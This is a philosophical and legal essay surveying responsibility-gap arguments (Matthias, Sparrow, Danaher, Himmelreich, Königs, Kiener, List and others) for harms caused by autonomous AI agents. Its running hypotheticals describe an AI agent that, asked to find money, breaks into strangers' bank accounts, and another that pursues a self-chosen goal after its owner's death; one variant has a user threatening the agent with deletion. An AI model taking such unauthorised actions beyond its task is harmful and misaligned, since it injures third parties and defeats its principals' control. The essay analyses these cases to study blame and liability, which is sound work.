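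According to Matthias, engineers cannot remove all such errors, because a system that learns by trial and error has to try things that turn out badly. The maker of a learning elevator may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible figure, but can't predict whether the elevator will strand a particular executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. Matthias also thinks it unrealistic to give up learning machines, since some tasks are too complex for any program that people can fully check.

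The second premise seems at least as plausible for today's AI agents as it was for elevators. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that an agent's behaviour depends on a system prompt, the user's request, the text the model generates, and what tools and other agents return. None of the people involved has complete control. But nobody has complete control over a horse, a car on an icy road or a new employee either, and people are still responsible for how they use them. The argument therefore depends on how much control responsibility requires, and over what.

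Matthias argues in a footnote that performance statistics don't help decide who is responsible for a machine's mistake. Even if 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance, a given elevator could still make a mistake. On this view, responsibility depends on control over the particular thing the machine did. Much of the later debate is about whether this view is right.

One of Matthias's examples suggests that lack of control can't be the whole problem. A technician on Earth steers a rover by radio during a Martian sandstorm, with a twenty-minute delay, and loses it in a hole. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost. This rover doesn't learn, and Matthias treats its loss as an ordinary accident. If losing the learning rover is more troubling, it may be because that rover chose its route.

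### Sparrow's robot war crime

Sparrow's argument in *Killer Robots* (2007) centers on choice. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The aircraft knows who they are and has reasons for killing them, perhaps that prisoners are expensive to guard or that the bombing will frighten others. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should be tried when the aircraft does it.

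The programmers are at fault if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the army accepted the risk. Sparrow's more important reason for excusing them is that a system that learns and chooses will sometimes choose what its programmers neither predicted nor wanted. He compares blaming them for that to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

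Sparrow next considers whether the commanding officer could be responsible. Armies already hold officers responsible when long-range shells land in the wrong place, and Sparrow accepts that the same rule could cover a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But an autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, and the orders it receives influence that choice without determining it. Sparrow argues that the more the choice is really the weapon's, the less fair it is to blame the officer for it.

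The last candidate is the machine itself. Sparrow rules it out because, in his view, only something that can be punished can be responsible, and no foreseeable machine could suffer in the way punishment requires.

Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make choices their commanders don't fully control but understand too little of what they are doing to deserve punishment. In Sparrow's view, a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the people killed in it, so it is wrong to use weapons if nobody can be held responsible for the deaths they cause.

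Sparrow's reason for excusing the officer resembles Glanville Williams's autonomy doctrine, which holds that an act that is truly one person's own can't also be another's. Williams applied it to informed adults, who can take responsibility for their choices. Sparrow argues that a machine's choice relieves the officer of responsibility even though the machine can't take it on, and it is hard to see why the choice should have that effect. A child's choice doesn't have it in criminal law, so the woman who sends a boy to steal watches is guilty of the theft.

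Nobody ordered Sparrow's aircraft to kill prisoners, so the closer comparison is with the boy who goes out for milk and steals a watch. The woman who sent him is innocent because she never intended a theft, not because the boy was free to choose. The same is true in case B, where it helps the user that the break-in was unwanted and unexpected. The agent's power of choice matters mainly because it makes unexpected acts more likely.

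### Nobody to punish

Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) makes an argument related to Sparrow's, but about everyday life rather than justice in war. It rests partly on psychology. When people suffer harm, they look for a culpable wrongdoer who deserves punishment, and many philosophers think they are right to do so. As robots do more of the world's work, they will cause more of its harm. But robots lack the mental capacities needed to deserve punishment, and their makers will often have neither intended the harm nor been reckless or grossly negligent about it. People will therefore want to punish someone when nobody deserves it, a mismatch Danaher calls a retribution gap.

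Danaher concedes that someone who believes in retribution need not see any injustice here, since nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. The danger is that people who can't satisfy their desire to punish may scapegoat a programmer who did nothing very wrong, or lose trust in the courts. Companies might even try to avoid blame by designing robots that look human enough to attract it.

A retribution gap differs from a compensation gap, in which a victim has nobody to claim money from. Compensation gaps can arise because negligence law generally requires that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Danaher thinks they are fairly easy to close. Legislators can make someone pay without proof of fault, make one party liable for another's acts, or set up an insurance fund.

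None of these measures makes anyone deserve punishment. In case B, a fund could repay the account holders in full, but compensation is separate from blame, and they could still ask who was to blame for robbing them. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes this distinction easy to miss. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, separates even the moral duty to compensate someone from blame, and suggests that it may be fair to make people pay for damage that was not their fault.

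Legislators could also try to close the retribution gap by making company executives answer for their robots as military commanders answer for their troops. Danaher warns that this may punish people who don't deserve it. After the Second World War, American forces executed the Japanese commander Tomoyuki Yamashita for crimes his troops committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he was allegedly unaware of the crimes. Convicting an executive in this way would give the public someone to punish, but the punishment would still be undeserved.

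Danaher's retribution gap covers more cases than a gap in blame, because Danaher thinks that ordinary negligence doesn't justify retribution. If the user in case B was somewhat careless in not checking what the agent was doing, the account holders could reasonably blame the user and perhaps sue, but nobody would deserve punishment as a thief. Most people would call this user responsible, so a retribution gap can exist without a responsibility gap.

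### Control over a risk

Himmelreich accepts, for the sake of argument, that responsibility requires control, but disagrees with Matthias about what a person has to control. On Himmelreich's definition, a commander controls an outcome if there is some order that would lead to the outcome if given, and the outcome would not occur otherwise. Both conditions must hold in all relevantly similar situations, so a lucky guess doesn't count as control.

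Suppose a commander sends an autonomous weapon to patrol a large region, out of contact, with orders to attack legitimate targets. The commander doesn't control whether the weapon bombs a particular target, because in similar situations it would have picked another target or none. But the weapon puts no target at risk unless the commander gives the order. Himmelreich concludes that the commander controls a "probabilistic outcome", and that this is enough control to make the commander answerable for taking the risk.

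Himmelreich supports this with the example of a killer who has two captives and a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer starts the machine, and it kills the first captive. The killer had no control over which captive died, but nobody would accept this as an excuse.

In case B, the user likewise could not control whether the agent would break into these particular accounts, but did control whether to send an agent to look for money and so risk a break-in. On Himmelreich's argument, it is fair to ask the user to justify taking that risk, even though the agent chose the means.

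However, the example of the two captives makes this argument seem stronger than it is. The killer's machine kills someone every time, whereas most users who ask an agent for money don't expect any crime. Himmelreich describes the outcome that the commander controls as "some target is bombed or no target is bombed". This covers everything the weapon might do once it is in the air, so controlling this outcome means little more than deciding whether to send the weapon.

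That is still a form of control, but Himmelreich does not claim that it always makes people blameworthy. If the head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers on a dangerous climb and one dies, the head must explain the decision. Whether the head deserves blame depends on what evidence they had and whether they were negligent or reckless. Himmelreich mostly sets aside the separate question of what a person must know to be responsible. In the version of case B in which everyone took care, this knowledge seems to be missing. The user had as much control as anyone who starts a machine, but no reason to think that this one would steal.

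There are other replies to Matthias. Himmelreich sets out three claims that can't all be true: that the commander lacks control over this bombing, that responsibility requires control, and that the commander is responsible for this bombing. Himmelreich rejects the last claim and says the commander is responsible for the risk instead. Others reject the second, arguing that people can be responsible for something beyond their control if it traces back to something they did control. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but could have refused the last drink. This argument works well for a user who ignored earlier break-ins, who could be to blame for the latest one and not only for the risk. It can't be used to blame the careful user, who made no earlier mistake to trace the harm back to.

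### When everybody took care

Königs thinks that people who believe in responsibility gaps have not explained when they occur. Suppose an engineer sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks, and it injures bystanders. The engineer is to blame, however unpredictable the vehicle was. Sparrow says much the same about negligent programmers. A gap can therefore arise only where nobody's carelessness or malice caused the harm. Königs then asks what conduct would be blameless if it led an autonomous system to do damage, but blameworthy if it led an ordinary machine to do so.

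Such conduct is hard to find in case B. A user who knew about last month's break-in and asked for money again is to blame, so there is no gap. A careful user is not to blame, but neither would a careful user of ordinary accounting software be if a freak fault moved strangers' money into their account. The agent's autonomy therefore makes no difference to what the user deserves.

Under Königs's definition, a gap exists only if the system's autonomy is the reason nobody is responsible, so the careful version of case B may not qualify. It does qualify under Himmelreich's definition, because a human who broke into the accounts would be responsible. Königs objects that this comparison is unclear, since one can always imagine a human with an excuse, but the natural comparison in case B is with an ordinary assistant who decides to steal. The faulty accounting program causes an accident, while the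 agent does something that looks like a burglary, yet nobody is responsible for it. This is probably what people find disturbing about gaps, even if it gives them no reason to blame the user.

Königs also argues that gaps would do little harm if they existed. Many fear that developers will stop taking care if nobody can blame them for what their systems do, but if carelessness is always blameworthy, they still have a reason to be careful. This argument is right about what developers deserve, but in practice someone has to prove that they were careless. A careless developer may say that the agent's behaviour was unforeseeable, and the account holders may find it hard to show otherwise.

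Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), replies to Königs that a responsibility gap that bothers nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. They disagree mostly about how to define a responsibility gap. Königs had already considered a definition that requires that someone *ought* to be answerable, and said that no gaps would exist under it. Danaher goes further than Königs, arguing in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that some gaps are welcome.

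Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that there are any responsibility gaps. They argue that either the harm is blameless or the blame falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers, regulators and others, depending on whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. In case B, we would ask how often agents of this kind turn a lawful request into a crime, and whether the developer should have released one with that record. An advantage of this approach is that people can ask these questions before anyone gets hurt. But if the risk was acceptable and the agent broke in anyway, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp have to agree with Matthias that nobody is to blame for the harm to the account holders, though they disagree with him about whether this is a responsibility gap or just misfortune.

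In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), Veluwenkamp responds to this confusion by arguing that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective, and proposes replacing it with two others, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Separating knowledge from control makes some sense, since Matthias's first premise combines them and the careful user in case B seems to lack mainly knowledge.

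### One gap, four gaps or none

*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard 2021) rejects the assumption that the technology creates a gap. Tigard's approach, which *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes as corrective and forward-looking, treats responsibility as more than blame for the past. In case B, the developer could retrain the agent, the user could restrict its access, and both could answer to the account holders for making these changes. These are sensible responses, but Matthias could accept them all, because people can take responsibility for preventing another break-in even if nobody deserves blame for this one.

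*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) also calls the gap a "mirage", but for a different reason. It argues that a system has no standing to bear responsibility at all unless it has everything needed to govern itself by norms. The paper holds that current optimization-based AI does not meet this condition, so responsibility stays with people: designers answer for the system's architecture, deployers for the setting they put it in, and operators for checking its work.

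As with the instrument view, the paper's conclusion that a person must be responsible doesn't follow from the premise that the machine can't be, since a storm can't bear responsibility either. Sparrow argues for the responsibility gap from a very similar premise, that the machine can't answer for itself. In case B, the paper gives a good reason to blame a user who failed to check the agent's work, but doesn't show that a user who did check must still be responsible.

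Philosophers may also be using the term "responsibility gap" for several problems. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four gaps. In a culpability gap, nobody can fairly be blamed. In a moral accountability gap, people can't explain to one another why something happened. In a public accountability gap, citizens don't get an explanation from the public bodies that make decisions about them. In an active responsibility gap, the people who build and use a system don't recognise or act on their duty to prevent harm.

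The distinctions are useful in case B because the gaps need different remedies. If the developer and the user can't say why the agent chose theft, better records of what it did might give the account holders an explanation. Those records wouldn't make anyone culpable, and they might confirm that nobody was to blame by showing that both people had been careful. The public accountability gap arises only if a public body was using the agent. The active responsibility gap would arise if developers came to think that preventing such break-ins wasn't their responsibility. Training and company rules could prevent that, even if nobody was to blame for the first break-in.

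### Answering without being at fault

People sometimes answer for things that were not their fault. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. It would be appalling if the driver shrugged and called it bad luck. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that the driver owes the child's parents an answer, which means acknowledging his part in the death, explaining what happened and assuring them that he had been careful.

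Under what Kiener calls "strict moral answerability", people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they did everything the obligation required. Unlike strict liability, it doesn't make anyone liable to pay or suffer punishment, and someone who took proper care can still escape blame. Kiener concludes that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap, because so many people contribute to what an AI system does.

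In one of Kiener's examples, an engineer writes software that makes a self-driving car speed up when the road looks clear. The software sometimes mistakes a brief break in fog for a clear road. The car's owner has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres would cause a crash alone, but together they do. Kiener thinks that both people have a duty to answer for the whole crash, and that adding more contributors would not remove either person's duty. The size of each person's contribution may affect how strong their duty to answer is.

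In case B, the developer, the testers and the user could all owe the account holders an answer if each had an obligation to guard against break-ins. The developer very likely had one. The user's obligation is less certain, though it seems reasonable to expect some precautions from anyone who gives an agent internet access and tells it to find money. For Kiener, people can be answerable when their contribution was necessary for the harm, even if it was not enough to cause it alone. Someone could therefore be answerable even if a court held that a later act had broken the causal chain.

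This gives the account holders something that money from a fund would not, but it is less than what Matthias and Sparrow thought was missing. Sparrow wanted someone to try for a war crime, and an officer who says "I took every precaution, and I'm sorry" is not a war criminal. Some philosophers doubt that the lorry driver is morally responsible even in Kiener's sense. David Shoemaker, for example, holds that people are answerable for what reflects their judgment, and the driver's judgment was not at fault.

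In an earlier paper, Kiener (2022) assumes that some AI systems do create responsibility gaps and asks whether people can close them at will. Kiener proposes that certain people can make themselves answerable by taking responsibility, somewhat as people can give permission by consenting. The developer in case B could tell the account holders that it will answer for what its agent did, without admitting any fault. The obvious weakness is that the developer might decline. Not everyone could take responsibility, either. If a passing stranger offered to do so for the break-in, the account holders would have good reason to be baffled.

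*The Accountability Horizon* describes Trystan Goetze's proposal as vicarious responsibility through "moral entanglement". Vicarious responsibility means answering for someone or something else because of one's relationship to it. Parents whose small child breaks a neighbour's window normally apologise and offer to repair it, even if they were watching the child carefully. Goetze's proposal helps explain why the developer's offer would be different from the stranger's, because the developer made the agent and released it, and so has a relationship with it that the stranger lacks. The same reasoning applies less clearly to a user who hired the agent for one afternoon.

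The comparison with parents also weakens Sparrow's argument for excusing programmers. Sparrow compared them to parents whose children have left home, but those children can usually answer for themselves. If an AI agent can't, its developer is more like the parent of a small child. The developer may not deserve blame for the break-in, but it can't disclaim all responsibility because the agent acted on its own.

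All of these proposals need a person who can be held to account. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an agent's owner may die while the agent carries on, or may hide behind anonymous shell companies. If the owner is hidden, someone may well be responsible, but investigators have to find them. A dead owner is a harder problem. Suppose that in case C, the agent decides on its own to get money and breaks into the accounts years after its owner's death. The owner may have been wrong to leave it running, but can no longer explain, apologise or face punishment. If the developer has also closed down, the account holders have only the agent left to question.

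## The view that an AI system could itself be an intervening agent

On this view, an AI agent is a full agent, and its choice can break the causal chain between the people behind it and the harm. If the agent in case B chose the break-in as freely as a human assistant could, the user might have the defence that a human assistant's crime would normally provide, and so might the developer.

The view is that an AI agent can meet the conditions Hart and Honoré set for a human intervener, and that an agent that meets them relieves the people who built or used it of responsibility. The first claim has serious philosophical support, much of it recent. The second is harder to defend, and the philosophers who argue for free will in AI have mostly not addressed it.

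### Free will without a mystery

Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders took an early step toward this view in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), arguing that whether something is an agent depends on the level of detail used to describe it. Someone reading a program's code sees only rules, but someone watching it work may see a system that responds to its surroundings, acts without waiting for a prompt and changes its own rules as it learns. Floridi and Sanders count such a system as an agent, and as a moral agent if its actions can do good or evil. They don't require it to have free will, mental states or responsibility.

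The claim that an AI system can be an intervening agent is easier to accept if it leaves out responsibility, but it is then less useful to a user who wants a defence. Glanville Williams wrote that the later actor who breaks the causal chain "replaces" the defendant "as the responsible actor", so an agent that can't be responsible can't replace the defendant in that sense, however much harm it does.

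The philosopher Christian List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, goes further and argues that an AI system has free will if it pursues goals based on something like beliefs and desires, if it has more than one course of action open to it, and if its own intentions make the difference to which one it takes.

To decide whether a system has these features, List asks whether the best explanation of its behaviour treats it as an agent making choices, not whether the features appear in its code. List adapts this method from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Political scientists, for example, explain votes by what voters want and believe, and nobody regards these explanations as placeholders for an account of the voters' neurons. By this standard a chess computer has no free will, because a rule that links each position on the board to a move explains its play just as well, and more simply.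 A system too complicated to explain with such a rule might have free will.

One objection is that a computer does only what its program and inputs determine, so it never has a real alternative. List replies that this is true only under a fine-grained description. The exact state of every circuit may fix what happens next, but the description "an agent that wants money and believes the passwords are weak" fits many different circuit states, and only some of them may lead to a theft. At the level at which people talk about choices, more than one thing can therefore happen. List defends human free will in the same way.

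In case B, suppose the agent considered chasing the user's unpaid invoices, selling some old furniture and breaking into bank accounts, and chose the break-in because it would bring in the most. To explain why it stole instead of selling the furniture, we would naturally mention its goal, its beliefs about the passwords and its comparison of the options. Its intention to break in also passes both parts of List's test for control. Without the intention there would have been no break-in, and with it, in similar circumstances, there would have been one. The user's request fails the second part if most agents would have responded to it by selling furniture. The crime seems to have begun with the agent's choice, which is the strongest argument for treating that choice as an intervening act.

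In *Artificial intelligence and free will*, Martela (2025) applies the same three conditions to agents that combine a language model with memory, planning and the ability to carry out plans. The two examples are Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and "Spitenik", a fictional killer drone. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Martela concludes that both seem to meet the conditions, that we need to assume they have free will to understand and predict them, and that the result applies broadly to agents already in use. Since one example is imaginary and the other plays a game, the study mainly shows how little this kind of free will requires.

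List also compares AI systems to companies, which arguably meet the three conditions. A company is an artificial agent without a body or feelings, yet courts treat its decisions as its own. This may be the best precedent for the view, though a company also has money that a victim can claim and directors who can explain what it did.

List holds that free will is necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient, because responsibility also requires a capacity for moral thought. Animals may have free will in this sense without being responsible for anything. That is a problem for anyone who wants to use the argument as a defence. If a man sets his dog on a neighbour, the dog's free will does not relieve him of responsibility, even if the dog chose how to attack.

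Martela takes a bolder view. Aalto University reports that moral responsibility may move from the developer to the AI agent, and quotes Martela as saying that AI is "getting closer and closer to being an adult". Williams required the later actor to have "reached responsible years", and even on Martela's account AI systems have not yet done so.

### What a system that feels nothing might lack

In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically just like a person but has no experiences. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that algorithms are a kind of moral zombie, and that they can be neither autonomous nor accountable because they feel nothing. On this view, understanding what it means to hurt someone requires having felt pain. A system without feelings can store a list of "values" and a weight for each, but Véliz denies that this amounts to valuing anything, and concludes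 that such a system can't act for moral reasons.

Véliz's argument is strongest where the wrong consists in making somebody suffer. It applies less clearly to theft, because an agent with no memory of pain could still represent the fact that the money belongs to other people and that they will miss it. Véliz could answer that this is different from grasping why their loss matters. That answer has some force, but it also shows how demanding her standard for agency is. Hart and Honoré's formula doesn't mention feelings, and List treats consciousness and free will as separate.

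Feelings may matter more to the question of respect that *Kennedy* raised. If an AI agent doesn't feel or value anything, it is hard to see whom a court would wrong by attributing the result to the user despite the agent's choice.

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a critique of List, accepts the three conditions as necessary but grants a system that meets them only "functional autonomy". Strong free will, it argues, requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in the light of one's values. It holds that this ability requires consciousness and emotions like the resentment people feel when they hold one another responsible, and that current systems have neither. Even if consciousness were not required, the agent in case B would fall short because it never questioned the goal the user gave it. The agent in case C comes closer because it chose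 its own goal.

### Hart and Honoré's test, word by word

An agent could fail to meet these philosophical standards and still pass the legal test, because "free" has a narrower meaning in law. As List notes, a judge doesn't ask whether a defendant controlled everything that formed his character.

A plain instruction does not make an act unfree in Williams's sense, since even urging leaves the choice with the person being urged. Training is harder to classify. A threat works on someone who already has wishes, by attaching a penalty to acting on them. Training gives the agent its wishes, so there was no earlier agent for the developer to pressure. Training may therefore not count as pressure, but that doesn't help a developer under the stricter reading of the rule, which depends on where the motive came from.

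The rule concerns pressure from a particular defendant, so the same act can be free in relation to one person and unfree in relation to another. Suppose the user also tells the agent that it will be deleted if it comes back with nothing. On List's method, we would ask whether the threat helps to explain the theft. If it does, the user pressured the agent, but the developer can still say that no threat from the developer led to the agent's choice. Anyone who argues that an AI agent has enough will to act freely should accept that people can also coerce it.

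An act is "deliberate" in the legal sense only if the later actor is highly culpable for the harm. An AI agent that lists five ways of getting money and compares the likely proceeds has arguably deliberated in the ordinary sense, but weighing options is not enough to meet the legal requirement. Another wording of Hart and Honoré's test, quoted in *Accountability and Intervening Agency* (Bazargan-Forward, 2016), makes this clearer by requiring that the second person intend the harm or be "recklessly courting it".

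The agent must therefore have weighed the harm itself. It comes close to meeting the condition if it represented the accounts as strangers' savings and went ahead because the sum was large. If it treated the password page as just another technical obstacle, it chose the means deliberately but not the harm. It may be difficult to find out which happened. List acknowledges the objection that a language model can answer inconsistently across users or prompts, which makes the agent's own explanation rather weak evidence.

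An agent can be "informed" only if it can know things. Some critics regard a language model as a "stochastic parrot" that produces likely strings of words and believes nothing. List cites Levinstein and Herrmann, who reply that accurate beliefs might help a model predict text, so training could produce them as a by-product. List also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that language models had learned internal representations of space and time, including individual artificial neurons that tracked them. This makes the agent's knowledge in case B something to investigate, as Levinstein and Herrmann think, but it does not prove that the agent knew it was stealing.

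If an agent can know things, a user can also hide things from it. The *Field* rulings suggest that a hidden purpose matters only if it changes what the later actor knows about the act or its danger. If a user falsely tells the agent that the accounts are the user's own and the passwords are lost, the agent is like a waiter who unknowingly serves a poisoned drink, and its choice relieves nobody of responsibility. Hiding only a plan to gamble the money away would not have this effect, because the plan has no bearing on the break-in. Agents are easy to deceive about what they are doing because much of what they know about a task comes from the person who sets it, so many dishonest users would lose the defence on this ground alone.

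A user who tells no lies poses a harder problem. Such a user might notice that a particular agent steals when a request for money sounds urgent and, wanting a theft, make an urgent request. The agent still knows exactly what it is doing, even though the user hides their aim, so it meets the "informed" condition.

The requirement that the second person is "not acting in concert" with the first excludes most of what AI agents do. An agent that carries out its user's instructions is acting in concert with the user, so free will makes no difference in case A. The philosopher Sven Nyholm, whom List quotes, would extend the point to AI systems generally, because he regards them as taking part in collaborations that humans "initiate, supervise, and manage".

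List answers that a system may need a prompt to start and still make choices once it is running. A hibernating animal is still an agent, and a drone that guards a coastline for a long time would have many chances to act on its own initiative. This is a fair reply about free will, but it doesn't show that the collaboration has ended. Only an agent that departs from its task could be an intervener. In case C the departure is complete, since nobody set the task. In case B the agent and the user shared the aim of getting money but not a plan to break in anywhere, and two people who share a lawful project are not usually acting in concert in a crime that one of them thinks up alone. The careful user can probably meet this part of the test. A user who had watched earlier break-ins and said nothing would find it much harder.

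This produces an odd result for developers, because an AI system is most likely to count as an intervening agent when it strays from its task, which is also what a badly made system does.

### Dispositions that somebody designed

If a developer argues that an AI agent's free choice broke the causal chain, others can reply that the developer made it the kind of agent that would choose that way. Philosophers have argued for decades about human versions of this problem.

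In Derk Pereboom's best-known thought experiment, neuroscientists manipulate a man called Plum into killing a woman for selfish reasons. Plum feels no compulsion and acts after weighing his reasons, yet many readers doubt that he is responsible. In a second version, the neuroscientists program Plum's way of reasoning only at the beginning of his life. In a third, his family and community train him strictly to reason that way, and in a fourth, his reasoning comes from ordinary causes in a deterministic world. Pereboom finds no difference between one version and the next that could make Plum responsible, and concludes that he is not responsible in any of them.

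In a similar case from Alfred Mele, a supremely intelligent being called Diana creates a fertilised egg. She combines its atoms as she does because she has worked out that the egg will grow into a man, Ernie, who thirty years later will judge a certain act to be best and perform it. Ernie reasons well and controls himself. The question is whether he is responsible for an act that Diana arranged before he was born.

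An AI agent looks much like Ernie, or like Plum in the second version. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä use Mele's work to argue that even a robot with every capacity of a moral agent could lack autonomy because of its history. Unlike Véliz's objection, theirs would still apply if the robot had feelings, because somebody would have designed the feelings too.

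Defenders of AI agency can reply that parents and teachers also shape people's choices, usually on purpose, and that nobody excuses an adult thief for that reason. Martela speaks of how we "parent" AI technology. The comparison is imperfect because a developer has more control than a parent. A developer selects the training data, decides what to reward, tests the result and can start again if it is unsatisfactory, while a child answers back and has friends, teachers and a temperament that nobody picked.

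Blomberg's *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action* gives a set of conditions that are together sufficient for responsibility. One is that the desires behind an act must not come from manipulation that bypassed the person's capacity to reason. Much of an AI system's training seems to bypass reasoning, because it adjusts the numbers inside the model directly instead of offering it arguments. But infants don't acquire their temperaments through argument either, and Blomberg allows that some of the conditions may not be necessary.

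In the third version of Pereboom's story, Plum's character also comes from a strict upbringing. Anyone who uses Plum to show that an AI agent isn't free therefore has to explain why the argument doesn't apply to human thieves too. If it did, nobody's choice could break a causal chain. Courts avoid this problem because they don't ask how a person's character was formed. A burglar's choice can still relieve the decorator who left the door unlocked of liability, even if the burglar's parents taught him to steal.

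The thought experiments are also weaker evidence against developers than they first appear. Diana wanted one particular act and knew that it would happen. Blomberg holds that this makes her responsible for what Ernie does, whether or not Ernie is also responsible. A developer who trained an agent to rob people would be in her position. The developer in case C wanted a useful product and, if careful, had no reason to expect a theft. Designing the agent may be enough to stop it from acting freely, but that doesn't mean the developer intended it to steal. This may leave the responsibility gap that Matthias described.

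### Whether a responsible agent would relieve anyone

Suppose an AI agent passes every part of the test and is morally responsible for the break-in. In the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's view, one person's responsibility for an outcome does not shrink simply because someone else is responsible too, so the agent's responsibility would not by itself reduce the user's. Many people would conclude that it does, as if each harm came with a fixed amount of blame to divide. Zimmerman rejected that assumption in two 1985 articles, *Sharing Responsibility* and *Intervening Agents and Moral Responsibility*.

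If two people carelessly light fires that merge and burn down a house, neither can claim to be half as much to blame because the other was also careless. If lightning turned out to have started the second fire, the person who lit the first would not deserve twice the blame.

Zimmerman still has to explain why an intervening agent so often seems to make a difference to our responsibility. Zimmerman suggests that the results of our actions are often hard to foresee and control when they depend on what other people do, and that this lack of foresight or control reduces our responsibility. On this account, the other person's free will does not reduce it further, and a freak gust of wind could reduce it in the same way.

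If Zimmerman is right, whether an AI agent has free will matters much less to the user's moral position than it seems to. What the user deserves still depends on whether the user took care, as in Königs's argument about autonomy. The agent's free will might make the agent blameworthy too, but it would not reduce the user's blame.

Blomberg presses the argument with a case about people who act on purpose. Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He knows that Mouzone murdered Omar's beloved and that Omar thinks the death was an accident. He tells Omar the truth, knowing there is an 80% chance that Omar will decide to kill Mouzone and succeed. Omar freely does so. In a companion case, Stringer shoots at Mouzone himself, again with an 80% chance of killing him. Blomberg argues that Stringer can be fully to blame for the killing in both cases, even though Omar is also fully to blame in the first. The law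 would not hold Stringer liable for the killing in the first case, because Omar's choice was free and Stringer told no lies.

The user who asks for money urgently, knowing what this agent does with urgent requests, is in much the same position as Stringer. On Blomberg's reasoning, that user is fully to blame for the theft even if the agent is also to blame.

One objection to Blomberg, which draws on work by Fred Dretske and Marius Usher, is that Stringer's control over the death is too fragile. If Omar had noticed a police car outside Mouzone's house, he might have gone home. Blomberg replies that blame depends on whether Stringer could intend and foresee the result, and that someone who knows enough can predict the result of a fragile chain. This reply is stronger for an AI agent, because a user could first test the same request a hundred times on copies of the agent and count the thefts,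 which Stringer could not do with Omar.

Bazargan-Forward also keeps the first person accountable, but argues that the second person's choice can wrong the first. In one example, a construction company employee carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal takes it for a joyride and damages property. If the vandal escapes, the property's owners may demand compensation from the employee. The vandal has therefore wronged the employee as well as the owners, by using the employee's mistake for a purpose the employee rejects. If the employee had instead forgotten the parking brake and the wind had pushed the bulldozer, the employee would have been unlucky but not wronged.

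If an AI agent can be an intervener, a careless user in case B may likewise have a complaint against it. That complaint is unlikely to help the user much when the account holders ask for their money back, because an agent without money, like a vandal who escapes, can't be made to pay.

A court could accept all of this about morality and still keep the legal rule. Sanford Kadish, a legal scholar who thought that criminal law could not treat voluntary acts as caused, admitted that the source of the intuition behind the rule was "a bit mysterious". Blomberg suggests that a firm rule may be good policy, even if it occasionally lets someone like Stringer go, because courts judge after the event and often can't establish what the first person foresaw. Whether the same rule would be good policy for AI agents depends on who would benefit from it.

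### Who would use the defence

*Legal Causation and AI* (2024), a chapter in *The Cambridge Handbook of Private Law and Artificial Intelligence*, identifies two main difficulties that AI creates for private law's rules on causation. One is that opaque systems make causation hard to prove, and the other is autonomy. The chapter warns that if the law can regard AI as an intervening agent, using it "would have liability-avoiding effects". It suggests that systems that provide information or make decisions may cause particular trouble, and considers whether AI sometimes justifies departing from the ordinary rules.

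Suppose a bank replaces the employee who approves its loans with an AI agent. The bank would normally be liable to customers for that employee's mistakes and misconduct. If a free choice by the agent broke the causal chain, the bank would gain a defence by replacing the employee with software. Its customers would also be worse off than the victims of a human intervener, because those victims could at least sue the person who intervened.

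The defence would also reward careless companies. A free intervening act can relieve even a careless person, as Hart and Honoré's test seems to do for the decorator, so a company would need to show that the agent had made its own decision, not that the company had taken any care. The easiest way to prepare for that would be to give the agent as much freedom and as little supervision as possible, which is roughly the opposite of what the law of negligence is meant to encourage.

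AI agents may still have free will, since a rule can have bad effects even if the philosophical claim behind it is true. But courts could accept List's theory and still refuse to let a company rely on its agent's free choice in a claim for damages, such as one by customers who lost their savings. Hart and Honoré's formula leaves room for this because it allows for exceptions and does not cover civil claims.

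The honest user in case B hardly needs the defence in criminal law, because they never intended a theft. The defence would be far more useful to a user who knew the agent would steal, wanted it to, and was careful never to ask it to steal.

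## The view that liability should not depend on a break in the chain

Many lawyers and legislators would prefer that courts never had to decide whether an AI agent acted freely when hearing a claim for damages. They think whoever profits from the system or could have made it safer should pay for its harms, whether the agent's act counts as a choice, a malfunction or an accident. In case B, the account holders have lost their savings and the agent has no money, but someone else profited from the agent or had a chance to stop it.

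This view concerns only civil liability. Someone who holds it can agree with Matthias that nobody is to blame for the break-in and still think the developer should pay for the damage.

An English court made a similar argument about steam engines in *Powell v Fall* (1880). Sparks from a traction engine had set fire to a haystack, and the court held the owner liable although nobody had been careless. The judge reasoned that if the profits from a machine won't pay for the damage it does, the machine is "mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed". Ramakrishnan (2026) quotes this passage in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* while arguing against such a rule for AI.

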